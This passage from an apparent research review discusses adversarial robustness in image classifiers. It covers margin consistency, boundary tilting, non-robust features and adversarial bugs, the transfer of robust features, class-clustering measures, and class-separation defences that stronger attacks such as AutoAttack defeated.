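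Both correlations were lower in the two exceptions, possibly for different reasons. The correlation between input margin and feature distance was 0.49 for XU80 and 0.57 for DI0, and the correlation between feature distance and logit margin was 0.64 for XU80 and 0.46 for DI0. XU80's larger problem therefore seems to be uneven stretching between the image and its features. In DI0, the attack more often reached the flat boundary well away from the nearest point on it.

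These results fit the hypothesis but do not confirm it. The features of x' lie on a flat boundary, so the feature distance can't be smaller than the feature margin. Under the hypothesis, the two are equal, and the ratio of input margin to feature distance should be the same for every image. Rank correlations test neither prediction, because they ignore the sizes of the distances. They would be high even if the stretching varied moderately from image to image.

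The logit margin might rank images correctly by robust radius even if the feature map doesn't preserve distances. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, a 2026 paper, proves that an image's robust radius is governed by its logit margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant near that image. The logit margin therefore gives the right order if this constant is similar for all images, or if it tends to be smaller where the margin is larger.

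Adversarial training may help even out the stretching, since it penalises the network wherever a small change has a large effect. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues offer some indirect support. In the space spanned by the directions they found around an image, they measured the ratio of the largest boundary distance in any sampled direction to the largest along the chosen directions. This ratio was consistently smaller in the adversarially trained network, which suggests that its boundary distances vary less with direction. But these measurements compare directions around a single image, whereas margin consistency depends on differences between images.

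### How far the measurements can be trusted

All the input margins in these experiments are estimates from adversarial attacks. Xu and colleagues found that FAB reliably reaches a locally nearest boundary point if it runs for long enough, but there may be a nearer one elsewhere. If the resulting errors are random, they would lower the measured correlation, and the true agreement would be stronger than measured.

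Errors that depend on the logit margin would be more worrying. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* describes experiments published in 2026 in which the gradient of the loss often vanished far from the boundary in networks trained long past their best test performance. An attack that relies on this gradient can stall on images with large logit margins. It would then overestimate their input margins, making the two margins seem to agree better than they do. FAB is less prone to this problem because it uses differences between class scores, which can keep changing where the loss is nearly flat. The agreement with AutoAttack is also reassuring, but only around 8/255.

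Formal verification could settle the matter for a few images by providing lower bounds on their input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues propose using the logit margin as a quick filter to select images for slow verification or a more thorough attack.

Neural collapse could also remove the signal, since complete collapse would give all training images the same logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and suggest that each image's remaining distance from its class mean carries information about its input margin. If so, the correlation should fall as training continues and the features gather more tightly. They leave this test to future work. It would require only saved checkpoints from one network's training run, with τ and the degree of collapse measured at each.

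The experiments cover only ordinary test images from the same source as the training data, though Ngnawé and colleagues also examined the adversarial images that FAB produced. Nearly all of these had logit margins far below the threshold for flagging vulnerable images, which is unsurprising because FAB stops as close to the boundary as it can. The result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the threshold and pushed the image further into the wrong class.

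Independent tests are scarce. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to data from 143 microscope slides of lung tumours, covering five subtypes. They used small logit margins to identify slides on which the classifier was unreliable, and gave those slides more weight in training. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as measures of alignment between features and logits. The original result compared logit margins with input margins, so these correlations don't replicate it.

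Sabouri Rad and colleagues also regard neural collapse as a threat to margin consistency, and add a contrastive loss to counter it. This loss pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, much as collapse does. They found that the loss clustered the features too tightly, so they added another term to preserve differences within each class.

The largest gap concerns ordinary training, because all 47 networks in the study, including those for l2 and ImageNet, had some form of robust training. Ngnawé and colleagues excluded ordinary networks because input margins may mean little when every image is vulnerable. This is reasonable at a budget of 8/255. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy and zero robust accuracy, and most input margins were below 4/255 in the ordinary network that Xu and colleagues measured.

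But τ doesn't depend on a budget, and it can still measure whether input margins between zero and 4/255 are in the right order. There appears to be no published value of τ for an ordinary network. If it were near zero, this would be strong evidence that robust training makes the features a better guide to the boundary. If it were 0.7, the features of ordinary networks would already rank images fairly well, though only at distances too small to be of much use, and robust training would mainly move the boundary further away.

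## Whether the weakness lies in the features or in the boundary drawn on them

The label a network assigns depends on its feature map and its linear head. If ordinary training produced good features but a badly placed boundary, a better head would make the network more robust. But if a tiny pixel change can give a cat image the features of a dog, no head will help, because the head receives only the features.

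The two best-known explanations of adversarial images are the position of the boundary among images and patterns in the data. Both predate the framing of features versus boundary, and neither is specifically about the last layer.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, asked how two classes can be well separated if every image in one is a tiny change away from the other. They answered that real images fill only a small part of pixel space. An accurate classifier's boundary must cross that part in the right place, but outside it the boundary can tilt and pass very close to the images.

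In an invented example, each image has two coordinates, x1 and x2. Cats lie near (−1, 0) and dogs near (1, 0), and x2 is nearly always close to zero. One classifier labels an image "dog" if x1 > 0, so a typical image is 1 away from its boundary. Another uses the rule x1 + 10·x2 > 0, which gives the same label on nearly all real images. But its boundary is only 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.1, from a typical image, and lowering x2 by slightly more than 0.1 changes the label of a typical dog to "cat".

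Tanay and Griffin measure a linear classifier's tilt as the angle δ between its weight vector and that of the classifier that picks the class with the nearer mean image. If the class means are 2R apart and the boundary passes through the midpoint between them, each mean is R cos δ from the boundary. This distance shrinks to zero as δ approaches 90 degrees. In the example, δ is about 84 degrees.

Tilting the decision boundary can reduce accuracy very little. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one-millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt can bring the boundary six times closer to the class means.

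Tanay and Griffin then trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which seek a wide-margin boundary, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They varied the regularisation, which here limits the size of the weights. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and reached about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest between these extremes. The weakly regularised classifiers had overfitted by tilting along directions in which the images vary little, and faint changes that looked like noise could fool them, as with deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguished tilt that improves accuracy on new images from tilt caused by overfitting, and suggested that deep networks have the second kind.

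Regularisation helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixels. Rescaling the data first, by two standard methods, left test error low, at 1.2% and 1.5%, but raised the tilt to about 86 and 90 degrees. In the worse case, a change of length about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to cross the boundary. Rescaling is a very simple feature map, so the SVM had found a wide margin in the rescaled features while its boundary almost touched the images in pixel space.

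Boundary tilting remained a hypothesis for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

The directions in which a network is vulnerable may also contain real information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this case using a broad definition of a feature, as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

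average of [ the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label, so a network will rely on fragile ones whenever they help.

To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong. They chose another class for each image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it accordingly. A dog that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

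| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. With random classes, a little of the accuracy may come from visible content that the attack added. The fixed version rules out this explanation more firmly. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get every dog in the test set wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also applies to real images. Overfitting can't explain this, because overfitted patterns wouldn't carry over to a new network and new images.

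Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network gave both images the same last-layer features, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was substantially robust. They concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset, though they accepted that adversarial images could have other causes.

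### Separating the two kinds of adversarial image

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of weakness exist and measured how common each is. They assume that networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn the same patterns from the data. An adversarial image should therefore affect all of these networks if it exploits such a pattern, but not if it exploits a quirk of one network.

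They trained four extra copies of the attacked network and averaged the copies' output probabilities. Their score for an adversarial image is

(distance between the copies' outputs for the original and the altered image) / (typical distance between their outputs for ordinary images of the two classes)

A score near 1 means that the copies also assign the altered image to the new class. A score near 0 means that the change barely affects their outputs, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image an adversarial bug.

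The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial images with a score below 0.1, for 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low even if the network's weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
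| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network used patterns that the copies shared. Bugs were common only at smaller budgets, but they still matter because they may determine the input margins of many of the most vulnerable images.

A new network learns almost nothing from bugs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. When they designed the altered images not to affect the copies, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Bugs are also fragile. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of them, but for only about 5% of ordinary adversarial images.

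SAM protected against bugs without making the shared patterns harder to manipulate. With or without SAM, an attacker needed an average l-infinity change of 0.013 (about 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale) to manipulate them. After adversarial training, the attacker needed 0.051. The SAM network's accuracy was still below 1% under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

The study also weakens the claim that the dataset determines which patterns a network learns. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images adjusted to contain only robust patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Under attacks at 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used shared patterns, so the network had again learned fragile patterns from images meant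 to exclude them.

The copies have the same architecture and training as the attacked network, so if all five shared a quirk unrelated to the data, the score would wrongly count it as a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds of adversarial image to lie on a continuum.

### Measuring the margin in chosen directions

If networks are vulnerable because they use fragile patterns, the boundary should be close to inputs in the directions that contain those patterns and far away in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They measured the input margin using a version of DeepFool that can move only in a chosen set of directions.

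The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, in which the classes differed along one direction and the rest was noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify every test point correctly. The median margin, meaning the smallest change that alters the network's classification, was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the change could use all 99 others. It rose to 102 when the change was limited to three fixed directions chosen from those 99, but was only 27.9 for three random directions, because random directions overlap slightly with the informative one. A poor choice of directions can therefore hide the difference in margin between informative and uninformative directions.

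The discrete cosine transform writes a real image as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. When the margin was measured in successive groups of frequencies, from low to high, networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the margins were similar at all frequencies.

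To test whether this pattern of margins was a property of convolutional networks in general, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern reversed on MNIST and ImageNet, though not exactly, so it depends on the data.

A 121-layer network (a DenseNet) trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had large margins at high frequencies. Its accuracy on the original test images was 89.7%, only about three percentage points lower than after training on the originals. The DenseNet trained on the originals had just 27.5% accuracy on filtered images. Two other architectures did better on the filtered images, at 47% and 61%, but both still lost a lot of accuracy.

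Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help tell the classes apart. "Only" is too strong if adversarial bugs exist, but the experiments provide good evidence for the general pattern.

The two older explanations may be compatible. Fine detail usually accounts for little of the variation in photographs, so a CIFAR-10 boundary that lies close to the images in high-frequency directions is tilted in much the way Tanay and Griffin described. But this tilt raises accuracy by about three percentage points, so it isn't simply overfitting. Tilt may reflect the use of fragile patterns when it improves accuracy, and a bug when it doesn't.

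### How small changes to the training images move the boundary

The boundary also depends on the exact position of the training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a second artificial dataset that a network could separate in two ways. A single straight boundary could separate the classes along one direction, but they were very close together. The classes alternated along another direction in bands 10 units apart, so a boundary midway between bands would be 5 units from every point.

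When the classes were no more than 0.2 from the midpoint along the first direction, the network did not use that direction and relied on the bands. Once the distance passed 0.5, it suddenly switched to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch. Ordinary training therefore produced a simple boundary about 0.5 from the classes rather than a complicated one that could have been 5 away.

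Adversarial training may exploit the same sensitivity. If an attack moves the training images far enough to close a small gap between classes, the network has to use other differences to tell the classes apart. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the changes to the images were at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. The changes had apparently made the network stop using some high-frequency patterns.

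Changing even a few training images can move the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of the 50,000 training images with correctly labelled adversarial versions, and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks, but changed far less around 1,000 others. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

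### Keeping the features and replacing the head

None of these experiments separates the feature map from the head, since training changed both. To separate them, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, took adversarially trained WideResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last part of each network, and retrained only that part on ordinary images. Retraining just the final layers slightly increased accuracy under attack, but robustness suddenly dropped as they retrained more of the earlier layers.

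They then froze the feature map completely and trained a new linear head for a different dataset, again using only ordinary images. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Feature map trained on | Training of the feature map | Budget | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 83.05 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 8/255 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
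| ImageNet | Ordinary | 5/255 | 90.49 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 5/255 | 88.33 | 22.66 |

The new heads were trained without adversarial images, so their robustness must have come from the feature map. But much of that robustness was lost in the transfer. Networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start had 45.84% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 53.11% at 5/255.

The zeros don't prove that every head would fail on ordinary features, because nobody trained these heads to be robust. A direct test would freeze an ordinary network's features and train only the head adversarially. Such training probably wouldn't help much, though. Sabour and colleagues altered photographs to match the features of other pictures, and any head with weights of moderate size would have to give both pictures in a matched pair nearly the same scores.

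A more complex head doesn't seem to help either. When Shafahi and colleagues put five hidden layers on top of ordinary ImageNet features, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected that the attack's gradients had vanished, and a second attack that avoids this problem brought accuracy back to 0.00%. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, reported that replacing the usual head made small networks more robust, but they used only a weak single-step attack, so this is much weaker evidence.

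Even when the features are robust, the head can still make the classifier less robust. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which a new head, trained from scratch on ordinary images, raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness by more. This seems to conflict with Shafahi and colleagues, who found no such loss when they retrained the final layers on the original dataset. Ilyas and colleagues' definitions offer a possible explanation. Adversarially trained features can still include some fragile combinations, and ordinary training gives weight to any combination that predicts the label. How much robustness survives may then depend on how closely the new head fits the ordinary images.

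### Training on images from across the feature-space boundary

*LADDER* (2022) describes an attempt to improve robustness using a boundary in feature space. The method fits a linear SVM to the last-layer features of two classes and moves an image's features perpendicular to the SVM's boundary. A generator network then turns the altered features back into an image. The classifier trains on both original and generated images, and each generated image keeps the label of the image it came from.

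The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack generated the attack images without access to the networks under test, which makes the images much easier to resist.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy on attack images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.99 | 42.31 |
| LADDER | 85.92 | 47.75 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 79.12 | 69.37 |
| TRADES | 74.32 | 73.79 |
| TRADES and LADDER | 80.70 | 76.78 |

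LADDER alone lost less ordinary accuracy than adversarial training but gained only about five points on the attack images. Under a direct PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, the MNIST networks' accuracy was 0.69% after ordinary training and 9.02% after LADDER. Moving the features in a random direction instead of along the normal gave 8.52%, so knowing the boundary's location made almost no difference. Adversarial training with a simple one-step attack on the pixels gave 76.28%.

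The generated images suggest why. As the features move along the normal, a 2 gradually turns into a 3, and near the boundary people find the digit ambiguous. These images differ visibly from the originals, whereas an attacker looks for pixel changes that leave the digit recognisable. Training on the generated images teaches the network about ambiguous digits but does little to stop small pixel changes from producing large changes in the features. That may also be why LADDER works better with TRADES, which trains on small pixel changes directly.

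## Whether the arrangement of classes predicts a model's robustness

To choose the most robust of several trained networks, we could attack each one or test it on images altered by fog, blur or noise. It would be quicker to look at how the classes lie in each network's feature space, which requires only unaltered images. Studies have found that networks with better-clustered classes tend to be more robust to corrupted images. But networks trained to push their classes apart have shown almost no resistance to strong attacks unless they also had adversarial training.

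### Cluster purity

In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models by the Structure of the Learned Feature-Space*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) compared 12 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, ten CNNs and two vision transformers. They removed each network's linear head, computed features for the test images and clustered those features in two ways. K-means splits them into a chosen number of clusters to minimize the squared distances to the cluster means. Multicut joins or separates images based on the distance between each pair, so the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance.

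Purity measures how well the clusters match the classes. It is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Suppose ten images form three clusters, one with four cats and a dog, one with three dogs, and one with a cat and a dog. The purity is (4 + 3 + 1)/10, or 80%.

To measure robustness, Ho and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test set with 19 kinds of corruption, such as frost, blur and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They divided a network's average accuracy on these images by its accuracy on the uncorrupted ones, so a network that lost no accuracy would score 1.

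Their best indicator is the product of the two purities divided by ordinary accuracy. Across the 12 networks, a straight-line fit to this indicator accounted for 87% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.87). K-means purity divided by accuracy gave an R² of 0.83. The table shows six of the networks.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | K-means purity (%) | Multicut purity (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Robustness |
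|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4 | 18.4 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 0.36 |
| BNInception | 73.5 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 38.3 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 58.6 | 64.3 | 39.6 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.6 | 52.1 | 80.5 | 41.1 | 0.55 |
| DeiT-Tiny (transformer) | 74.5 | 60.0 | 91.9 | 47.0 | 0.63 |
| DeiT-Small (transformer) | 81.2 | 70.8 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 0.71 |

DenseNet-121 and DeiT-Tiny are almost equally accurate on uncorrupted images, and the one with purer clusters is more robust to corruption. But ResNet-50 has much purer clusters than BNInception and is no more robust.

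Much of the correlation arises because more accurate networks are also more robust. Ordinary accuracy alone has an R² of 0.71 when calculated from the same published results. The three least robust networks, AlexNet and two VGG networks, also have a large influence on the fit, and without them R² falls to about 0.62 for the purity indicator and 0.46 for accuracy. Purity seems to add information, but nine networks are too few to show how much.

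Multicut purity also fails to penalise splitting a class into many small clusters. If every image had its own cluster, purity would be 100%. DeiT-Tiny scores 91.9% on multicut purity but only 33.0% on a stricter measure that matches each class to a single cluster. Using the stricter measure for both clustering methods lowers the combined indicator's R² from 0.87 to 0.62.

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler indicator based on distances:

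Δ = (mean + standard deviation of distances within classes) − (mean + standard deviation of distances between classes)

A low Δ should mean that the classes are well separated, but its R² with robustness was only 0.27. The paper concludes that such distances are not suitable as a direct indicator of robustness. Scale may be part of the problem, since rescaling a network's features changes Δ but not the clusters that k-means finds. A version of Δ that corrected for scale might predict robustness better.

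### The same indicator under attack

A network can resist fog or blur but not an attack, so Ho and colleagues tested the two separately. They attacked the 12 networks with DeepFool and with a single-step gradient attack, at several perturbation sizes. At sizes where the networks differed clearly, the purity indicator's R² was 0.66 for DeepFool and 0.44 for the single-step attack. The correlation was weaker for very small perturbations, which hardly affected any network, and for very large ones, which no network withstood.

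These results are weaker than those for corruption and narrower in scope. None of the 12 networks had adversarial training, so the experiment only compares how quickly fragile networks fail and doesn't test whether purity can be used to distinguish them from networks trained to resist attacks.

### Counting neighbours until the class changes

In *k∗ Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) proposed a measure that uses only the order of an image's neighbours. For each image, they rank the other images from nearest to furthest in feature space. The image's k∗ value is the rank of the nearest image from another class.

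For example, suppose the features are points on a line, with cats at 0, 1, 3 and 10 and dogs at 7 and 9. The two nearest neighbours of the cat at 0 are cats, and the third is the dog at 7, so its k∗ value is 3. The cats at 1 and 3 also have a value of 3. The cat at 10 has a dog as its nearest neighbour, so its value is 1. Dividing these values by the number of cats gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25.

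Kotyan and colleagues classify each class by the skewness of these values, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation:

- Above 0.5, the class is fractured. Most values are low, as when other classes lie between several small groups of its images.
- Between −0.5 and 0.5, it is overlapped. Some images are deep inside the class and others are mixed with another class.
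- Below −0.5, it is clustered. Most values are high.

The cats have a skewness of about −1.15, so they count as clustered despite the stray at 10.

Skewness depends on the shape of the distribution, not on how high the values are. If most images in a class had a value of 0.3 and a few had 0.1, the class would count as clustered, although all its values are low. In practice the labels seem reasonable, since the average value in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 0.10 for fractured classes, 0.37 for overlapped and 0.61 for clustered.

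That network fractured 935 of the 1,000 classes and still reached 76% accuracy. Kotyan and colleagues point out that a network can classify a class's images accurately even if they form several separate groups. They also acknowledge that using ranks discards distances, so k∗ values can't show how far any image is from a boundary.

They then compared networks with and without adversarial training:

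| Architecture | Training | Fractured classes (of 1,000) | Average k∗ value | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 935 | 0.12 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 975 | 0.07 | 65.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 650 | 0.26 | 81.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 895 | 0.11 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | Ordinary | 652 | 0.26 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | Adversarial | 823 | 0.15 | 72.9 |

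In all three pairs, the network trained to resist attacks had more fractured classes, so choosing the less fractured network would have meant choosing the one without adversarial training. The ordinary and adversarial versions came from different sources, so their training may have differed in other ways. The ResNet-50 counts also come from the class scores rather than the last-layer features. The ordinary ResNet-50 had 837 fractured classes in its last-layer features.

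### The comparison on RobustBench

A year later, Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that more robust networks fracture their classes less. They computed k∗ values for the networks in RobustBench, which has separate categories for robustness to corruption, to l2 attacks and to l-infinity attacks. These are their averages for CIFAR-10:

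| Networks robust to | Average skewness per class | Fractured classes | Overlapped classes | Clustered classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 1.76 | 4.05 | 4.11 | 1.82 |
| l2 attacks | 0.72 | 5.63 | 2.79 | 1.58 |
| l-infinity attacks | 0.38 | 8.55 | 1.36 | 0.08 |

The columns for skewness and number of fractured classes put the networks in opposite orders. The corruption-robust networks are the most fractured by skewness and the l-infinity-robust ones the least, and Kotyan and colleagues give this order in their text.

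The counts appear to be wrong. An average skewness of 0.38 over ten classes means a total of 3.8. In the bottom row, 8.55 classes have a skewness above 0.5, so they contribute more than 4.27. The 1.36 overlapped classes can subtract at most 0.68, and there are almost no clustered classes to subtract more. The row is therefore possible only if nearly all the fractured classes are barely above the threshold, or if the rare clustered ones are extremely skewed. Swapping the counts in the top and bottom rows would make them agree with both the skewness and the text, so they were most likely mixed up, though only the original data could confirm this.

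Even the corrected order would reveal little about robustness, since the categories contain different networks with different training. It also doesn't hold for every network. Kotyan and colleagues report that the l-infinity version of one large WideResNet fractures its classes more than the l2 version. On ImageNet, the corruption-robust and l-infinity-robust networks barely differ, averaging 757 and 760 fractured classes.

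Their main conclusion rests on a different comparison, between networks within the RobustBench categories. Networks with higher ordinary and robust accuracy tended to have lower skewness, but because both accuracies rise together, we can't tell which of them goes with better clustering. The ImageNet pairs help separate the two, because adversarial training makes a network more robust while lowering its ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained networks were more fractured, the opposite of what we would expect if clustering followed robustness. The results of both studies make sense if k∗ values mainly follow ordinary accuracy.

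### Training networks to separate their classes

Better architectures and training methods could improve both the clusters and the robustness without either causing the other. A more direct test is to change how well the classes are separated and measure the effect on robustness.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that small perturbations succeed mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. They gave each class a learned centre, called a prototype, and added this term to the training loss for each image:

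(distance from the features to their own prototype) − (average, over the other classes, of the distance from the features to that class's prototype plus the distance between the two prototypes)

One training loss, when lowered, gathers each class around its prototype and pushes the prototypes apart. It was applied at several depths of a 110-layer ResNet and tested on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack under an l-infinity limit of 0.03. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.01% to 27.2%, or to 46.7% with adversarial training as well, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed above 90%.

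The theoretical argument is that if an attack within the budget can move an image's features by at most λ, and the features of images from different classes are more than 2λ apart, the network can resist every such attack. This is correct, but the new term controls only the distances between classes, and λ can grow along with them.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the class centres before training. All the centres are at the same distance from the origin, with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. This is the regular arrangement that ordinary networks approach in neural collapse. The loss is then simply

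½ ||h(x) − (centre of the correct class)||²

They reasoned somewhat differently. Robust training seems to need more data than ordinary training, and they hoped that packing the features densely around each centre would make better use of the available images.

Pang and colleagues tested their loss against both standard PGD and versions of PGD that target the new loss directly. Under a 50-step targeted attack of this kind at 8/255, a 32-layer ResNet trained with the new loss had 24.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for the usual loss under standard PGD. With centres placed at random, accuracy was 18.4%, so wide spacing seemed to help. The gain was much smaller when the new loss was combined with adversarial training, from 53.9% to 55.0% in one version and from 47.8% to 53.5% in another.

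### What stronger attacks found

A year later, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to test 49 networks from recent papers on defences. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, and a network has to withstand all four. For 48 of the 49 networks, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for eight it was more than 30 percentage points lower.

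The table gives results for the class-separation defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also includes standard adversarial training and a method by Mao and others that adds metric learning, which likewise draws images of the same class together and pushes other classes away.

| Method | Adversarial training | Architecture | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | Not stated | ResNet-110 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
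| Pang and colleagues | No | ResNet-110 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
| Pang and colleagues | Yes | ResNet-32 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Mao and others | Yes | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Standard adversarial training | Yes | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

Without adversarial training, Pang and colleagues' network had no robustness left. Mustafa and colleagues' network had almost none, but its accuracies don't match those of either version described above, so the result may not apply to the adversarially trained version.

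Mustafa and colleagues had checked for gradient masking, in which a network seems robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. Their network passed the usual checks. For example, attacks with many steps worked better than single-step attacks, and attacks with full access to the network worked better than those without it. But their PGD attack took only ten steps. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD reduced accuracy to between 4% and 17%, depending on the step size.

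The wide separation between class centres may itself have kept some attacks from finding the weakness in Pang and colleagues' network. In their ten-class networks, each centre is 10 from the origin, so any two centres are about 14.9 apart. Suppose an image's features are exactly at the correct centre, and each class's score is minus half the squared distance to its centre. The correct class's score is then about 111 higher than any other, and the softmax gives each rival a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds both this probability and the gradient of the usual loss to zero, so an attack that relies on that gradient has no direction in which to change the image.

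The results fit this explanation. The AutoAttack component that uses the usual loss left the network with 89.48% accuracy. Another attack from the same paper instead uses a ratio of score differences. For a correctly classified image, it tries to raise

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change this ratio, so a large lead can't make the ratio's gradient vanish. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.49%. A version in AutoAttack that uses a slightly different ratio and aims at a chosen wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

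Vanishing gradients can't explain why Pang and colleagues' own attack also fell short, because their loss doesn't saturate in this way. Their untargeted attack may have fallen short because it only pushes the features away from the correct centre, which is not necessarily towards another class, whereas AutoAttack tries all nine wrong classes in turn.

Separation may still help a little when combined with adversarial training. Mao and others' network was 3.4 points more robust than the standard one with the same architecture, though other differences in training could account for this. The AutoAttack results include no standard ResNet-32 to compare with Pang and colleagues' network. Samanta and colleagues' 2026 method, which gives each class its own block of features, did no better than ordinary training under 20-step PGD. Some of the networks with robust accuracies of about 66% or more on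 RobustBench come from papers on data augmentation, generated training images and architecture.

These experiments are strong evidence that separating the classes is not enough to make a network robust to attacks. A regular arrangement is not necessary either, since Su and colleagues trained robust networks without neural collapse. Features packed around ten widely spaced centres should have very pure clusters and high k∗ values, so Pang and colleagues' network would probably score highly on both measures, even though AutoAttack fooled it on every image. A correlation between either measure and robustness found among ordinary networks may therefore not hold for a network trained to have well-separated classes.

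### Noise and rotation

Separation seems more useful against changes that nobody has designed to fool the network. Pang and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with random noise and on images rotated by up to 30 degrees:

| Training | Accuracy with noise (%) | Accuracy with rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 52.0 | 83.5 |
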